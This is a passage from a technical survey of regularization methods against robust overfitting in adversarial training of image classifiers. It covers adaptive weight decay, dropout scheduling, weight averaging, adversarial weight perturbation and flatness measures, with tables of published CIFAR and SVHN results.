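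For example, with λ_awd = 0.022, a learning rate of 0.1 and invented norms of ‖w‖ = 10 and ‖∇L‖ = 0.5, the decay coefficient is λ_t = 0.022 × 0.5/10 = 0.0011. The gradient moves the weights a distance of 0.05, and the decay moves them 0.0011 toward zero, which is 2.2% as far. If the gradient norm later rises to 2, the new coefficient is 0.0044, and averaging it with the old one gives 0.1 × 0.0011 + 0.9 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.0041. The decay is still about 2% as large as the gradient step. If the coefficient had stayed at 0.0011, it would have been 0.55% as large.

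The rule amounts to replacing the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with (λ_awd/2)‖w‖‖∇L‖, treating the gradient norm as a constant. The ordinary penalty depends only on the weights, but the adaptive one also falls when the loss gradient is small, so it doesn't keep shrinking the weights of a network that has reached a flat region of the loss. A larger gradient increases the penalty, which should make it harder for the network to fit a few difficult images. Ghiasi and colleagues found some support for this in ordinary training with 20% of the labels changed at random, where adaptive decay improved test accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-100 and two on CIFAR-10.

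For adversarial training, they tuned both kinds of decay on six datasets, held out 10% of the training images to choose a checkpoint, and tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Best fixed coefficient | Robust, fixed | Robust, adaptive | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive |
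|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9·10⁻⁴ | 45.19 | 50.03 | 84.31 | 87.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5·10⁻⁴ | 22.53 | 27.15 | 60.15 | 61.39 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.1·10⁻³ | 16.73 | 19.74 | 47.87 | 48.46 |
| SVHN | 5·10⁻⁷ | 44.16 | 47.10 | 92.04 | 93.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.9·10⁻⁴ | 78.73 | 79.24 | 83.96 | 85.42 |
| Flowers | 5·10⁻³ | 32.35 | 39.22 | 90.98 | 90.39 |

Robust accuracy improved on every dataset and clean accuracy on all but Flowers. Early stopping, by contrast, usually gains robustness at some cost in clean accuracy. (The text of the paper puts the CIFAR-100 gain at 5.08 points. The table implies 4.62, which also matches the relative improvement of 20.5% that the text gives.)

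The adaptive setting also transferred better between datasets. The best fixed coefficient varied by a factor of 10,000, while the best λ_awd ranged only from about 0.014 to 0.067. Adaptive weight decay also produced much smaller weights, with a norm of 7.1 instead of 35.6 on CIFAR-10. Because Wide ResNets use batch normalization, smaller weights don't necessarily mean that the network computes a simpler function.

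The gain from adaptive weight decay depends on the length of training. In a second set of CIFAR-10 runs, Ghiasi and colleagues varied the number of epochs and chose the best fixed weight-decay coefficient for each. The figures are again AutoAttack accuracies in per cent.

| Epochs | Fixed decay | Adaptive decay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 46.6 | 51.2 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 4.3 |
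| 300 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 4.3 |

Fixed decay did best in the shortest run and got steadily worse in longer ones, even though each checkpoint was chosen using a held-out set. Much of adaptive decay's gain at 200 epochs therefore comes from comparing it with a baseline that had trained for too long. When each method uses its best training length, adaptive decay scores 51.2 and fixed decay 48.0, a difference of 3.2 points. Adaptive decay also got worse with longer training, losing 2.4 points between 100 and 300 epochs. On ImageNet, in a setting where fixed decay caused no overfitting, the two methods performed about equally well.

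### Comparison with better-trained baselines

The fixed-decay result of 45.19% is low compared with other work. Pang and colleagues got 48.51% from a ResNet-18, a much smaller network, with the usual weight decay coefficient of 5·10⁻⁴ and no tuning. Even the worst of their WRN-34-10 models, with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, reached 46.43%.

| Experiment | Network | Weight decay | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
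| Ghiasi and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | fixed, 8.9·10⁻⁴ | 84.31 | 45.19 |
| Ghiasi and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | adaptive | 87.08 | 50.03 |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | fixed, 5·10⁻⁴ | 82.52 | 48.51 |
| Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | fixed, 5·10⁻⁴ | 86.07 | 52.19 |

The experiments differ in several ways, most of which favour Pang and colleagues. Their Wide ResNet has six more layers, and they trained with ten attack steps instead of seven. They appear to have used all 50,000 training images, while Ghiasi and colleagues trained on 45,000. None of this explains why a ResNet-18 did better than a tuned WRN-28-10, because the Wide ResNet should have had an advantage of several points.

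The learning rate schedule is a more likely cause. Pang and colleagues kept the rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs and trained for only ten more after reducing it. Ghiasi and colleagues lowered it along a cosine curve over 200 epochs, so their networks spent many epochs at the low rates where robust overfitting occurs. Rice and colleagues also found that the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch cosine schedule was worse than the best one from a schedule with an abrupt reduction.

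Adaptive decay therefore makes up for much of the damage done by a long, gradual schedule without lowering clean accuracy, which is useful to someone who doesn't want to tune the schedule. These comparisons don't show that adaptive decay improves on a well-timed schedule with fixed decay. Training the same network on Pang and colleagues' schedule with each kind of decay would be a fairer test.

Another result suggests that adaptive decay has a real but smaller advantage. Ghiasi and colleagues combined fixed and adaptive decay with ASAM, an optimizer that looks for weights around which the loss is flat. On CIFAR-100, fixed decay at 5·10⁻⁴ gave 22.55% accuracy under AutoAttack. Retuning the coefficient to 2.8·10⁻³ raised this to 26.38%, and adaptive decay reached 29.54%. Retuning therefore accounts for more than half of adaptive decay's apparent seven-point gain. The remaining 3.2 points are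 harder to dismiss because the retuned baseline had also trained for only 100 epochs.

### Which norm to penalize

All these experiments penalize the Euclidean length of the weights, whatever the attack. Theory suggests that the best penalty depends on the attack's norm. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, worked this out for linear classifiers with two classes, where the worst perturbation has an exact formula:

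$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} |\langle w, \delta\rangle| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

This is the same quantity as the εmn of Goodfellow and colleagues. The norm on the right is the dual of the attack norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

Two weight vectors can have the same ℓ2 penalty but differ greatly in how much an ℓ∞ attack can change their outputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, one vector might put a weight of 1 on a single value, while another spreads its weight evenly over all of them and also has a Euclidean length of 1. The ℓ2 penalty is the same for both. But the ℓ1 norm is 1 for the first and √3072, or about 55, for the second, so an ℓ∞ attack can change the second vector's output about 55 times as much.

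Vilucchio and colleagues connect this to generalization through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on a given sample. Robust test error is at most the robust training error (counting narrow successes as errors), plus twice this complexity, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. For n training examples and a suitable penalty, they show that

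$$\text{complexity} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{n}}\,\sup_{w}\,\|w\|_\star$$

where C depends on the data and the penalty, ‖w‖⋆ is the dual norm, and the supremum is over all the weight vectors that the penalty allows. Only the second term depends on the attack. If the penalty limits the Euclidean length of w to W, then for an ℓ∞ attack on inputs with d values, the dual norm can be as large as W√d. The second term becomes (εW/2)√(d/n), which is large when the budget is large and examples are scarce relative to the dimension. Limiting the ℓ1 norm to W directly removes the factor √d.

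A bound may be loose, so they also calculated the robust error exactly for Gaussian data, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. Under ℓ∞ attacks, with each penalty tuned to its best strength, ℓ1 outperformed ℓ2 when the attack budget was large and data were scarce, because it left fewer points close to the decision boundary. The best penalty exponent moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget increased.

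Results from deep networks partly agree with this. Regularization does seem to matter more when the attacker has more freedom. When Ghiasi and colleagues varied the CIFAR-10 budget, the gain from adaptive decay grew from 0.5 points at 2/255 to 2.3 at 4/255, 3.7 at 6/255 and 4.9 at 8/255, before falling to 3.7 at 16/255. The advice to use ℓ1 has less support, since Rice and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty did no better than early stopping. Their result is consistent with the linear case, where the ℓ1 norm of the weights determines how far an ℓ∞ attack can change the classifier's output, because the sum of absolute weights over all the layers of a deep network is only loosely related to that change.

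The theory also connects weight decay with early stopping. Vilucchio and colleagues note earlier work showing that gradient descent on a linear model without a penalty is equivalent to using an ℓ2 penalty that weakens as training continues, so stopping sooner corresponds to a stronger penalty. If something similar holds in deep networks, the two remedies have partly the same effect, which would help explain why Rice and colleagues gained so little by combining them.

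### Dropout and stochastic depth

Dropout regularizes a network by setting each unit's output to zero with probability p at each training step. It usually divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p to keep their expected value the same. At test time, all units are active. A layer with k units has 2ᵏ possible sub-networks that share one set of weights, and each update trains one of them. Because any unit may be dropped, training discourages units from depending on one particular other unit and spreads what the network learns across more units.

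Stochastic depth applies the same idea to whole blocks of layers. In a residual network, a block takes an input h and outputs h + f(h). During training, stochastic depth keeps f with probability s and otherwise passes h on unchanged. At test time, the block outputs h + s·f(h), its average output during training. With s = 0.8, for example, training skips f in about one update in five, and testing multiplies f(h) by 0.8. Skipping layers also makes training faster.

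Both techniques create a difficulty in adversarial training that doesn't exist in ordinary training. The attack computes its perturbation from the network's gradient, and with dropout the gradient depends on which units are active. Suppose PGD crafts a perturbation δₘ against the sub-network with mask m, and the trainer then updates the sub-network with a different mask m′. For that sub-network,

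$$L(\theta, m', x+\delta_m, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, m', x+\delta, y)$$

and the inequality is usually strict. The network trains on something weaker than the worst case.

An attack computed on the full network can help a sub-network left by dropout. In an invented example, two units compute 3x and −2x, the output is their sum, x, and the answer is correct when the output is positive. Starting from x = 1 with a budget of 0.5, an attacker lowers x to 0.5. Dropout with p = 0.5 then removes the first unit and doubles the second, so the output becomes −4x. This gives −4 on the clean image and −2 on the attacked one, so the attack has moved the output closer to positive. To harm this sub-network, the attacker should have raised x.

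Dropout can be combined with adversarial training in several ways, all imperfect. Turning dropout off while crafting the attack targets the full network that will be deployed, but not the sub-network being updated. Using the same mask for the attack and the update produces an attack suited to that sub-network, though perhaps a poor one for the full network. Drawing a new mask for each of the ten PGD steps produces a perturbation that works moderately well against many sub-networks. The mismatch between networks may be more severe with stochastic depth, because removing one block changes the input to every later block.

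Some evidence suggests that a mild mismatch between the mode used to craft attacks and the mode used to update the network is harmless. Batch normalization, like dropout, behaves differently in training, when it uses statistics from the current batch, than in testing, when it uses stored averages. Pang and colleagues compared attacks crafted in each mode, always updating the network in training mode. Across six architectures, crafting attacks in test mode changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. But dropout can alter a network's gradients much more than switching the normalization mode does.

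Leaving dropout on at test time could also make the model look more robust than it is. An attack that uses one random gradient per step may fail because it targets the wrong sub-network. The attacker can avoid this by averaging gradients over many masks.

*Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces InfoDrop, a form of dropout that drops some units more often than others. Its motivation is that image classifiers rely heavily on local texture, such as fur, and less on shape. InfoDrop compares each small patch of a layer's input with the patches around it to estimate q, the probability of seeing such a patch in that neighbourhood. The patch's self-information, I = −log q, is low for repetitive texture and plain areas and high for edges and corners. InfoDrop drops the corresponding output unit with a probability proportional to exp(−I/T).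 A small T confines dropping to units for the least informative patches, and as T grows, the method approaches ordinary dropout.

Shi and colleagues report that InfoDrop makes networks more robust and that adding it to adversarial training increases robustness further. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that adversarial training alone makes networks less dependent on texture, so the effects of the two methods may partly overlap.

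### Dropout and weight penalties in single-step training

Dropout has had a much larger effect on catastrophic overfitting, the collapse of single-step training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, tracked how the collapse develops by dividing the loss on attacked images by the loss on the same images without the attack. A ratio above 1 means the attack increases the loss. When they trained a small network on MNIST with single-step attacks, the ratio rose at first, then fell rapidly, and was below 1 after about 2,000 updates. From then on, the attacked images were easier for the network to classify than the clean ones, and training on them no longer helped it resist real attacks.

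To check that this was overfitting, they used a separate, normally trained network to prepare a fixed set of attacked validation images. The loss on these images began to rise just as the ratio began to fall. With multi-step attacks, the ratio rose and then levelled off, and the validation loss showed no such increase.

Earlier researchers had tried dropout in single-step training and seen no significant improvement. Vivek and Babu attribute this to where the dropout layers were placed. Image classifiers usually have dropout only after their fully connected layers, near the output, so the convolutional layers, which do most of the processing, can still overfit to the single-step attack. When Vivek and Babu placed dropout after every non-linear layer, the MNIST network became much more robust to PGD. The best dropout probability was 0.4. At higher probabilities, accuracy fell on both clean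 and attacked images.

Since the best probability depends on the network, they replaced the constant with a schedule. Dropout starts at a high probability P and falls in a straight line to zero:

$$p_i = \max\!\Big(0,\; P\,\big(1 - \tfrac{i}{rM}\big)\Big)$$

where i is the current update, M is the total number of updates and r is the fraction of training during which dropout is active. On CIFAR-10 they used P = 0.5 and r = 0.5 over 100 epochs, so the probability was 0.25 at epoch 25 and zero from epoch 50 on. This puts the strongest regularization in the early period when the collapse begins and lets the full network train undisturbed later.

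The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a WRN-28-10 at a budget of 8/255, with accuracies in per cent.

| Training method | Clean | Single-step attack | PGD-7 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 94.04 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 159 |
| Single-step with scheduled dropout | 82.01 | 51.99 | 45.66 | 187 |
| PGD | 85.70 | 53.96 | 47.23 | 820 |
| TRADES | 87.20 | 56.34 | 50.03 | 1,558 |

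Plain single-step training produced a network that classified attacked images better than clean ones and had no resistance to PGD. On CIFAR-10, scheduled dropout brought PGD-7 accuracy to within 1.6 points of PGD training in less than a quarter of the time. Vivek and Babu's description of the two as on a par is fair for that result, since accuracy varied by more than a point between their three runs, but PGD training was 3.6 points ahead on MNIST and 5.7 on Fashion-MNIST. An attack that looks for the smallest harmful perturbation needed an average ℓ2 distance of 0.71 to fool the CIFAR-10 network with scheduled dropout and 0.88 to fool the PGD-trained one. Scheduled dropout therefore prevents the collapse seen in single-step training but doesn't fully match multi-step training. It was designed for single-step attacks, so its success doesn't show that dropout would reduce the slower robust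 overfitting that occurs with PGD.

Weight decay has been less effective against the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of constraining the weights of a ResNet-18 during single-step training on CIFAR-10, with a large perturbation budget of 16/255. Averaged over three runs, the network trained with an ℓ2 penalty still lost its robustness late in training. Clipping extreme weights helped somewhat, but training remained unstable and the collapse could return at any time.

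Their explanation is that a collapsed network contains a separate pathway that recognizes the single-step perturbation itself, much as a network with a planted backdoor responds to a hidden trigger. In collapsed networks they found a few weights far larger than the rest of their layer, and they suspect that these weights form most of the pathway. They therefore multiply each weight's deviation from its layer's average magnitude by

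$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\text{deviation}}{\text{average magnitude}} - 10\Big)$$

and add the result to the loss. For a weight whose deviation equals the average, this factor is about 0.0001, so the penalty is negligible. At ten times the average the factor is 1, and at fourteen times it is about 55.

With this penalty, all three single-step runs stayed stable. Final accuracy was 36.2% under PGD-10 and 15.7% under AutoAttack, compared with zero under both for the unmodified method. The penalized figures are low partly because the budget is twice the usual one. Clean accuracy fell from 80.8% to 74.8%. An ℓ2 penalty strong enough to suppress a few extreme weights also shrinks the ordinary weights the network needs to classify images. The contrast between the two penalties suggests that catastrophic overfitting depends more on a few extreme weights than on the overall size of the weights, though ℓ2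 might not fail at every strength, given how much the coefficient matters in PGD training. Scheduled dropout may work for a related reason, since a pathway through a few units is of little use when any of them may be dropped.

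## Weight averaging and flat minima

Weight decay limits the size of a network's weights, while weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation affect which weights training arrives at. Weight averaging evaluates a running average of the weights rather than the latest ones. Adversarial weight perturbation trains the network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. Researchers usually explain both techniques by flatness, the idea that a network generalizes better if small changes to its weights hardly affect its loss.

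### Flatness of the robust loss

The loss on training images and the loss on test images are different functions of the weights, so their minima lie in slightly different places. Suppose a network has a single weight, and its best value for the test images is 0.1 away from its best value for the training images. If each loss is 0.10 + 50d², where d is the distance from its own minimum, training reaches a loss of 0.10, but the test loss there is 0.60. If each loss is instead 0.12 + 2d², the training loss is slightly higher, at 0.12, but the test loss is only 0.14. The second minimum generalizes better because it is flatter, so the same distance of 0.1 adds less to the loss.

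For adversarial training, the relevant loss is the robust loss, R(θ), which is the average loss over a set of images after an attack on each of them. Stutz and colleagues measured its flatness in two ways:

$$\text{average-case} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\,[R(\theta+\nu)] - R(\theta), \qquad \text{worst-case} = \max_{\nu}\, R(\theta+\nu) - R(\theta)$$

Here ν is a change to the weights. The average-case measure uses random changes, and the worst-case measure uses the change that raises the loss most. Both give the increase in loss, so a lower value means a flatter minimum.

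The size of the weight change ν needs a limit that doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but a fixed change to the weights would then have a different effect. Stutz and colleagues therefore limited the change in each layer to a fraction ξ of the length of that layer's weight vector. Without such a correction, measured flatness can be an artefact of the weights' scale. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of curvature, was 1,990 for their baseline network. Rescaling the weights changed it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

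The attack also has to target the network with the changed weights. Earlier researchers used one fixed set of adversarial images and found no link between flatness and robust generalization. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) argues that this method underestimates the loss, because images that fool the original weights may not fool the changed ones. Wu, Xia and Wang reran PGD for every change to the weights.

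They used that method to track a ResNet-18 through 200 epochs of PGD training on CIFAR-10. The loss landscape stayed flat until about epoch 103, when robust test accuracy peaked, and then became sharper as the robust generalization gap widened. By the end, the network had 84% robust accuracy on the training set and 43% on the test set. They saw the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and learning rate schedules.

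### Averaging the weights

The usual form of weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The decay rate τ determines how quickly older weights lose influence on the average. The weights from k steps ago contribute a share of (1 − τ)τᵏ. With τ = 0.999, the latest weights contribute 0.1%, and the average age of the weights is 999 steps, or about 2.6 epochs at 391 steps per CIFAR-10 epoch. Half of the average comes from the last 693 steps, or 1.8 epochs, and 95% from the last 7.7 epochs. With τ = 0.995, which *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) gives as a common choice, the average age is about half an epoch.

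Averaging weights helps partly because training is noisy. Each step follows the gradient of one small batch, so the weights jump around a good region without settling in its centre. If a weight alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, its average stays near 1.0. The average of points around the edge of a valley in the loss tends to lie nearer the bottom, so researchers expect the loss to be flatter there.

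Weight averaging can also stand in for an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. Training several networks adversarially takes a lot of compute, and *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) points out that it's also hard to choose what to attack. A perturbation that targets each member separately isn't the worst case for the ensemble, while one that targets the whole ensemble is too weak to train the individual members. Weight averaging avoids this problem because PGD attacks the current network during training. The averaged weights form a single network that takes no more compute to run than any other.

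*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) compares five training methods on CIFAR-10, with and without weight averaging. The table shows percentage accuracies for three of them, averaged over three runs of a WRN-34-10. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network tends to misclassify.

| Method | Averaging | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
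|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | no | 86.88 | 54.15 | 51.35 |
| PGD training | yes | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 |
| TRADES | no | 85.48 | 56.06 | 53.16 |
| TRADES | yes | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| MART | no | 84.69 | 55.67 | 50.95 |
| MART | yes | 78.41 | 56.04 | 48.94 |

Averaging raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.2 to 2.6 points for four of the five methods, with little effect on clean accuracy. The fifth, MART, gained slightly under PGD-20 but lost two points under AutoAttack, so testing only with PGD would have wrongly suggested that averaging helped. Averaging also helps with newer methods. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), it generally made small networks somewhat more robust when they learned from a larger robust one.

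But averaging doesn't stop robust overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the robust accuracy of the averaged weights also declines after the learning rate is reduced. This happens because overfitted weights gradually replace earlier ones in the average. At τ = 0.999, the share of the average that comes from before a given moment shrinks by about a third every epoch. Five epochs after the best checkpoint, weights from that checkpoint or earlier still make up 14% of the average. After ten epochs they make up 2%, and after 50 their share is negligible.

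If the weights drift steadily in one direction, the average lags them by about 2.6 epochs. For the baseline of Stutz and colleagues, a ResNet-18, robust test error under AutoAttack rose from 54.6% with early stopping to 62.8% at the end of 150 epochs. That is less than 0.1 points per epoch, so the lag should lower the error by about a quarter of a point. With weight averaging, the final error was 60.0%, which is 2.8 points lower. Unless they averaged over a much longer period, most of that gain must have come from something else, probably from cancelling noise. Early stopping helped far more, lowering the error with averaging from 60.0% to 53.0%.

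Averaging over a longer period would delay overfitting further, but it would also keep poor weights from early in training. The original form of stochastic weight averaging reduces this problem by starting late and giving every later epoch equal weight. Fifty epochs after averaging starts, however, the first five would still supply 10% of the average. Dong and colleagues therefore warn that the effect on overfitting may depend strongly on both the starting epoch and the decay rate. Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging also helped when extra training images had removed the late decline caused by overfitting. They then combined averaging with CutMix, a form of data augmentation.

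### Adversarial weight perturbation

Averaging might lead to flatter weights as a side effect, while adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), from Wu and colleagues, makes flatness part of the training objective. AWP minimizes R(θ + v), where v is the small change to the weights that raises the robust loss R most. This objective equals the ordinary robust loss R(θ) plus the increase caused by v. In the single-weight example above, with a change of 0.1, it is 0.60 at the sharp minimum and 0.14 at the flat one, so minimizing it would favor the flat minimum despite its higher training loss.

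For each batch of images, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Run PGD-10 on the current network to perturb the images.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on those images with respect to the weights, and move the weights in the direction that raises the loss. In each layer l, the move is

$$v_l = \gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta_l} L}{\|\nabla_{\theta_l} L\|}$$

3. Compute the gradient again on the same images at the moved weights, θ + v.
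4. Restore the original weights and update them with the gradient from step 3, which gives θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + v).

The constant γ sets the length of the move as a fraction of the length of the layer's weight vector. If γ = 0.005 and the weight vector has length 10, the move has length 0.05. Unlike an image perturbation, v is the same for every image in the batch, so it has to raise the loss on many images at once. Ordinary PGD training uses eleven gradient computations per batch, and this method adds one more. Wu and colleagues measured about 8% more training time. Taking more steps to compute v made little difference.

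They trained ResNet-18s for 200 epochs with and without AWP and tested them with PGD-20. The table gives robust test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Perturbations are limited to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm.

| Dataset | Budget | Best, PGD | Final, PGD | Drop | Best, AWP | Final, AWP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 53.36 | 44.49 | 8.9 | 59.12 | 55.87 | 3.3 |
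| SVHN | ℓ2 | 66.87 | 65.03 | 1.8 | 72.57 | 67.73 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 52.79 | 44.44 | 8.4 | 55.39 | 54.73 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 69.15 | 65.93 | 3.2 | 72.69 | 72.08 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 27.22 | 20.82 | 6.4 | 30.71 | 30.28 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 41.33 | 35.27 | 6.1 | 45.60 | 44.66 | 0.9 |

AWP raised the best robust accuracy by 2.6 to 5.8 points, so it improved on early stopping, which none of the remedies that Rice and colleagues tried on the original data had done. It also removed almost all of the drop on both CIFAR datasets. On SVHN a substantial drop remained, and under the ℓ2 attack it was larger than without AWP, though the final accuracy was still higher.

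Wu and colleagues reran ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, cutout and mixup in the same setting, and again none of them beat early stopping. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, AWP lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 82.0% at the best checkpoint. It raised clean accuracy on SVHN and under every ℓ2 attack.

The gains were smaller for larger networks and under AutoAttack. On a WRN-34-10, AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD training, from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES, and from 51.10% to 54.23% for MART. The PGD baseline is close to the 52.19% that Pang and colleagues got with the same architecture and well-chosen weight decay, so the comparison is reasonably fair. For a WRN-28-10 also trained on pseudo-labelled images, accuracy rose by only half a point, from 59.53% to 60.05%, perhaps because the extra data had already reduced overfitting.

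AWP reduced the gap far more than it improved test accuracy. In Stutz and colleagues' AutoAttack tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had a gap of 52.1 points at the end of training without AWP and 11.2 points with it. Of that 40.9-point reduction, 8.5 points came from lower test error and 32.4 from higher training error, which rose from 10.7% to 43.1%. With early stopping for both, AWP's test error was only one point lower (53.6% against 54.6%), which is within the sampling error for a sample of 1,000 test images.

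The strength γ therefore has to be tuned as carefully as a weight decay coefficient. Wu and colleagues found clear improvements for γ between 0.001 and 0.005. At 0.02 the loss was flattest and the gap smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both the training and test sets. Stutz and colleagues found that robust overfitting returned if the perturbation was too weak. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) criticizes AWP for having no criterion for how far the weights should move, and proposes one.

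### Averaging with self-distillation

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined weight averaging with self-distillation. In distillation, a network learns to match another network's predicted probabilities as well as the correct labels. It is self-distillation when the other network, the teacher, has the same architecture. Chen and colleagues used one teacher that had undergone adversarial training and another that had undergone ordinary training. As AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* explains, the loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

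$$L = a\,L_{\text{adv}} + b\,D_{\text{robust teacher}} + c\,D_{\text{standard teacher}}$$

The first term is the ordinary adversarial loss, and the other two measure how far the network's predictions are from each teacher's. The teachers' probabilities are softer targets than the labels because they assign some probability to the wrong classes. Both teachers must be trained beforehand, so the method requires considerably more computation than averaging alone. The released code, *Alleviate Robust Overfitting*, loads the teachers' saved weights at the start.

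Across five datasets and several attacks and training methods, Chen and colleagues report gains of 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy and 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy. The comparison is presumably with early stopping, because on most datasets the drop in robust accuracy that early stopping avoids is larger than the reported robust gains.

The two parts seem to contribute differently. In the WRN-34-10 comparison above, averaging alone added 2.6 points of robust accuracy to PGD training but only 0.1 points of clean accuracy. Most of the improvement in clean accuracy therefore probably came from distillation, especially from the standard teacher, or simply from training for longer than early stopping allows. (In Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 run, clean accuracy rose by 2.2 points between the best checkpoint and the last.)

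Chen and colleagues regarded weight averaging and the standard teacher as essential additions to the robust teacher for mitigating robust overfitting. But Dong and colleagues found that the robust teacher alone was enough to mitigate it on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, after they tuned how soft its predictions were and how much weight they received. On this evidence, well-tuned distillation does more than averaging to prevent robust overfitting, while averaging adds a modest amount of robustness whether or not overfitting occurs.

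### Does flatness predict robust generalization?

Stutz and colleagues tested the flatness explanation by comparing many training methods on CIFAR-10. Across all their networks, average-case flatness correlated with robust test loss at 0.85 (0.87 by rank), with flatter networks having lower loss on attacked test images. For worst-case flatness, the kind that AWP targets, the correlation was only 0.54. Flatter networks also tended to have a smaller difference between training and test loss, and a smaller rise in test loss after the best epoch.

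The table shows some of their results at the end of training. Errors are percentages under AutoAttack, and the last two columns show how much the robust loss increases when the weights change. Entropy-SGD is an optimizer that seeks flat regions, label smoothing replaces each correct label with a slightly less certain one, and SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

| Method | Robust test error | Average-case increase | Worst-case increase |
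|---|---|---|---|
| PGD baseline | 62.8 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight averaging | 60.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| SiLU | 60.0 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Extra unlabelled data | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Extra data and AWP fit the explanation well, but weight averaging doesn't, because it lowered the error without much changing average-case flatness. This may be because flatness was measured at the end of training, when the average contained only overfitted weights. Still, the result counts against the common claim that averaging works by finding flatter minima. Entropy-SGD was the flattest by the average-case measure, but its error was nearly ten points higher than with extra data.

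A larger comparison gave a much less favourable result. Kim and colleagues calculated a range of measures on the training set for each of their 1,344 networks and compared them with the gap under PGD-10. They used Kendall's rank correlation, τ (unrelated to the decay rate τ), which compares networks in pairs. It is 1 if the network with the higher measure always has the larger gap, −1 if it always has the smaller gap, and 0 if the measure doesn't help predict which gap is larger. A value of 0.6 means the two rankings agree on about 80% of pairs.

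If sharp minima caused large gaps, measures of sharpness should correlate positively with the gap. The measure of Stutz and colleagues had a correlation of −0.36, so networks with sharper minima tended to have smaller gaps. This is partly because the collection includes networks with hardly any robustness, which also have hardly any gap. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the networks with a robust training loss of at most 1.5.

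| Measure | All networks | Robust training loss ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Loss increase under adversarial weight changes | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| The same, with a correction for scale | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| Loss on clean training images | −0.23 | −0.62 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 |

Among the more robust networks, the negative correlations nearly vanished, but no positive ones appeared. Another flatness measure, based on how far the weights can move before accuracy changes much, had a correlation of 0.59 with the gap over the whole collection. Kim and colleagues attribute this to differences in the measure between robust and non-robust networks. Among networks with similar robust training loss, its correlation with the gap was −0.19.

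Path norm, computed by squaring all the weights and feeding the network an input of all ones, was a better predictor of the gap. Boundary thickness, which measures the width of the uncertain zone between classes, predicted it for networks with low training loss and for those trained with plain PGD, but not across training methods. The product of the layers' weight norms had a correlation of 0.37 with the gap when Kim and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture, and 0.18 otherwise. This gives some support to weight decay, which penalizes those norms.

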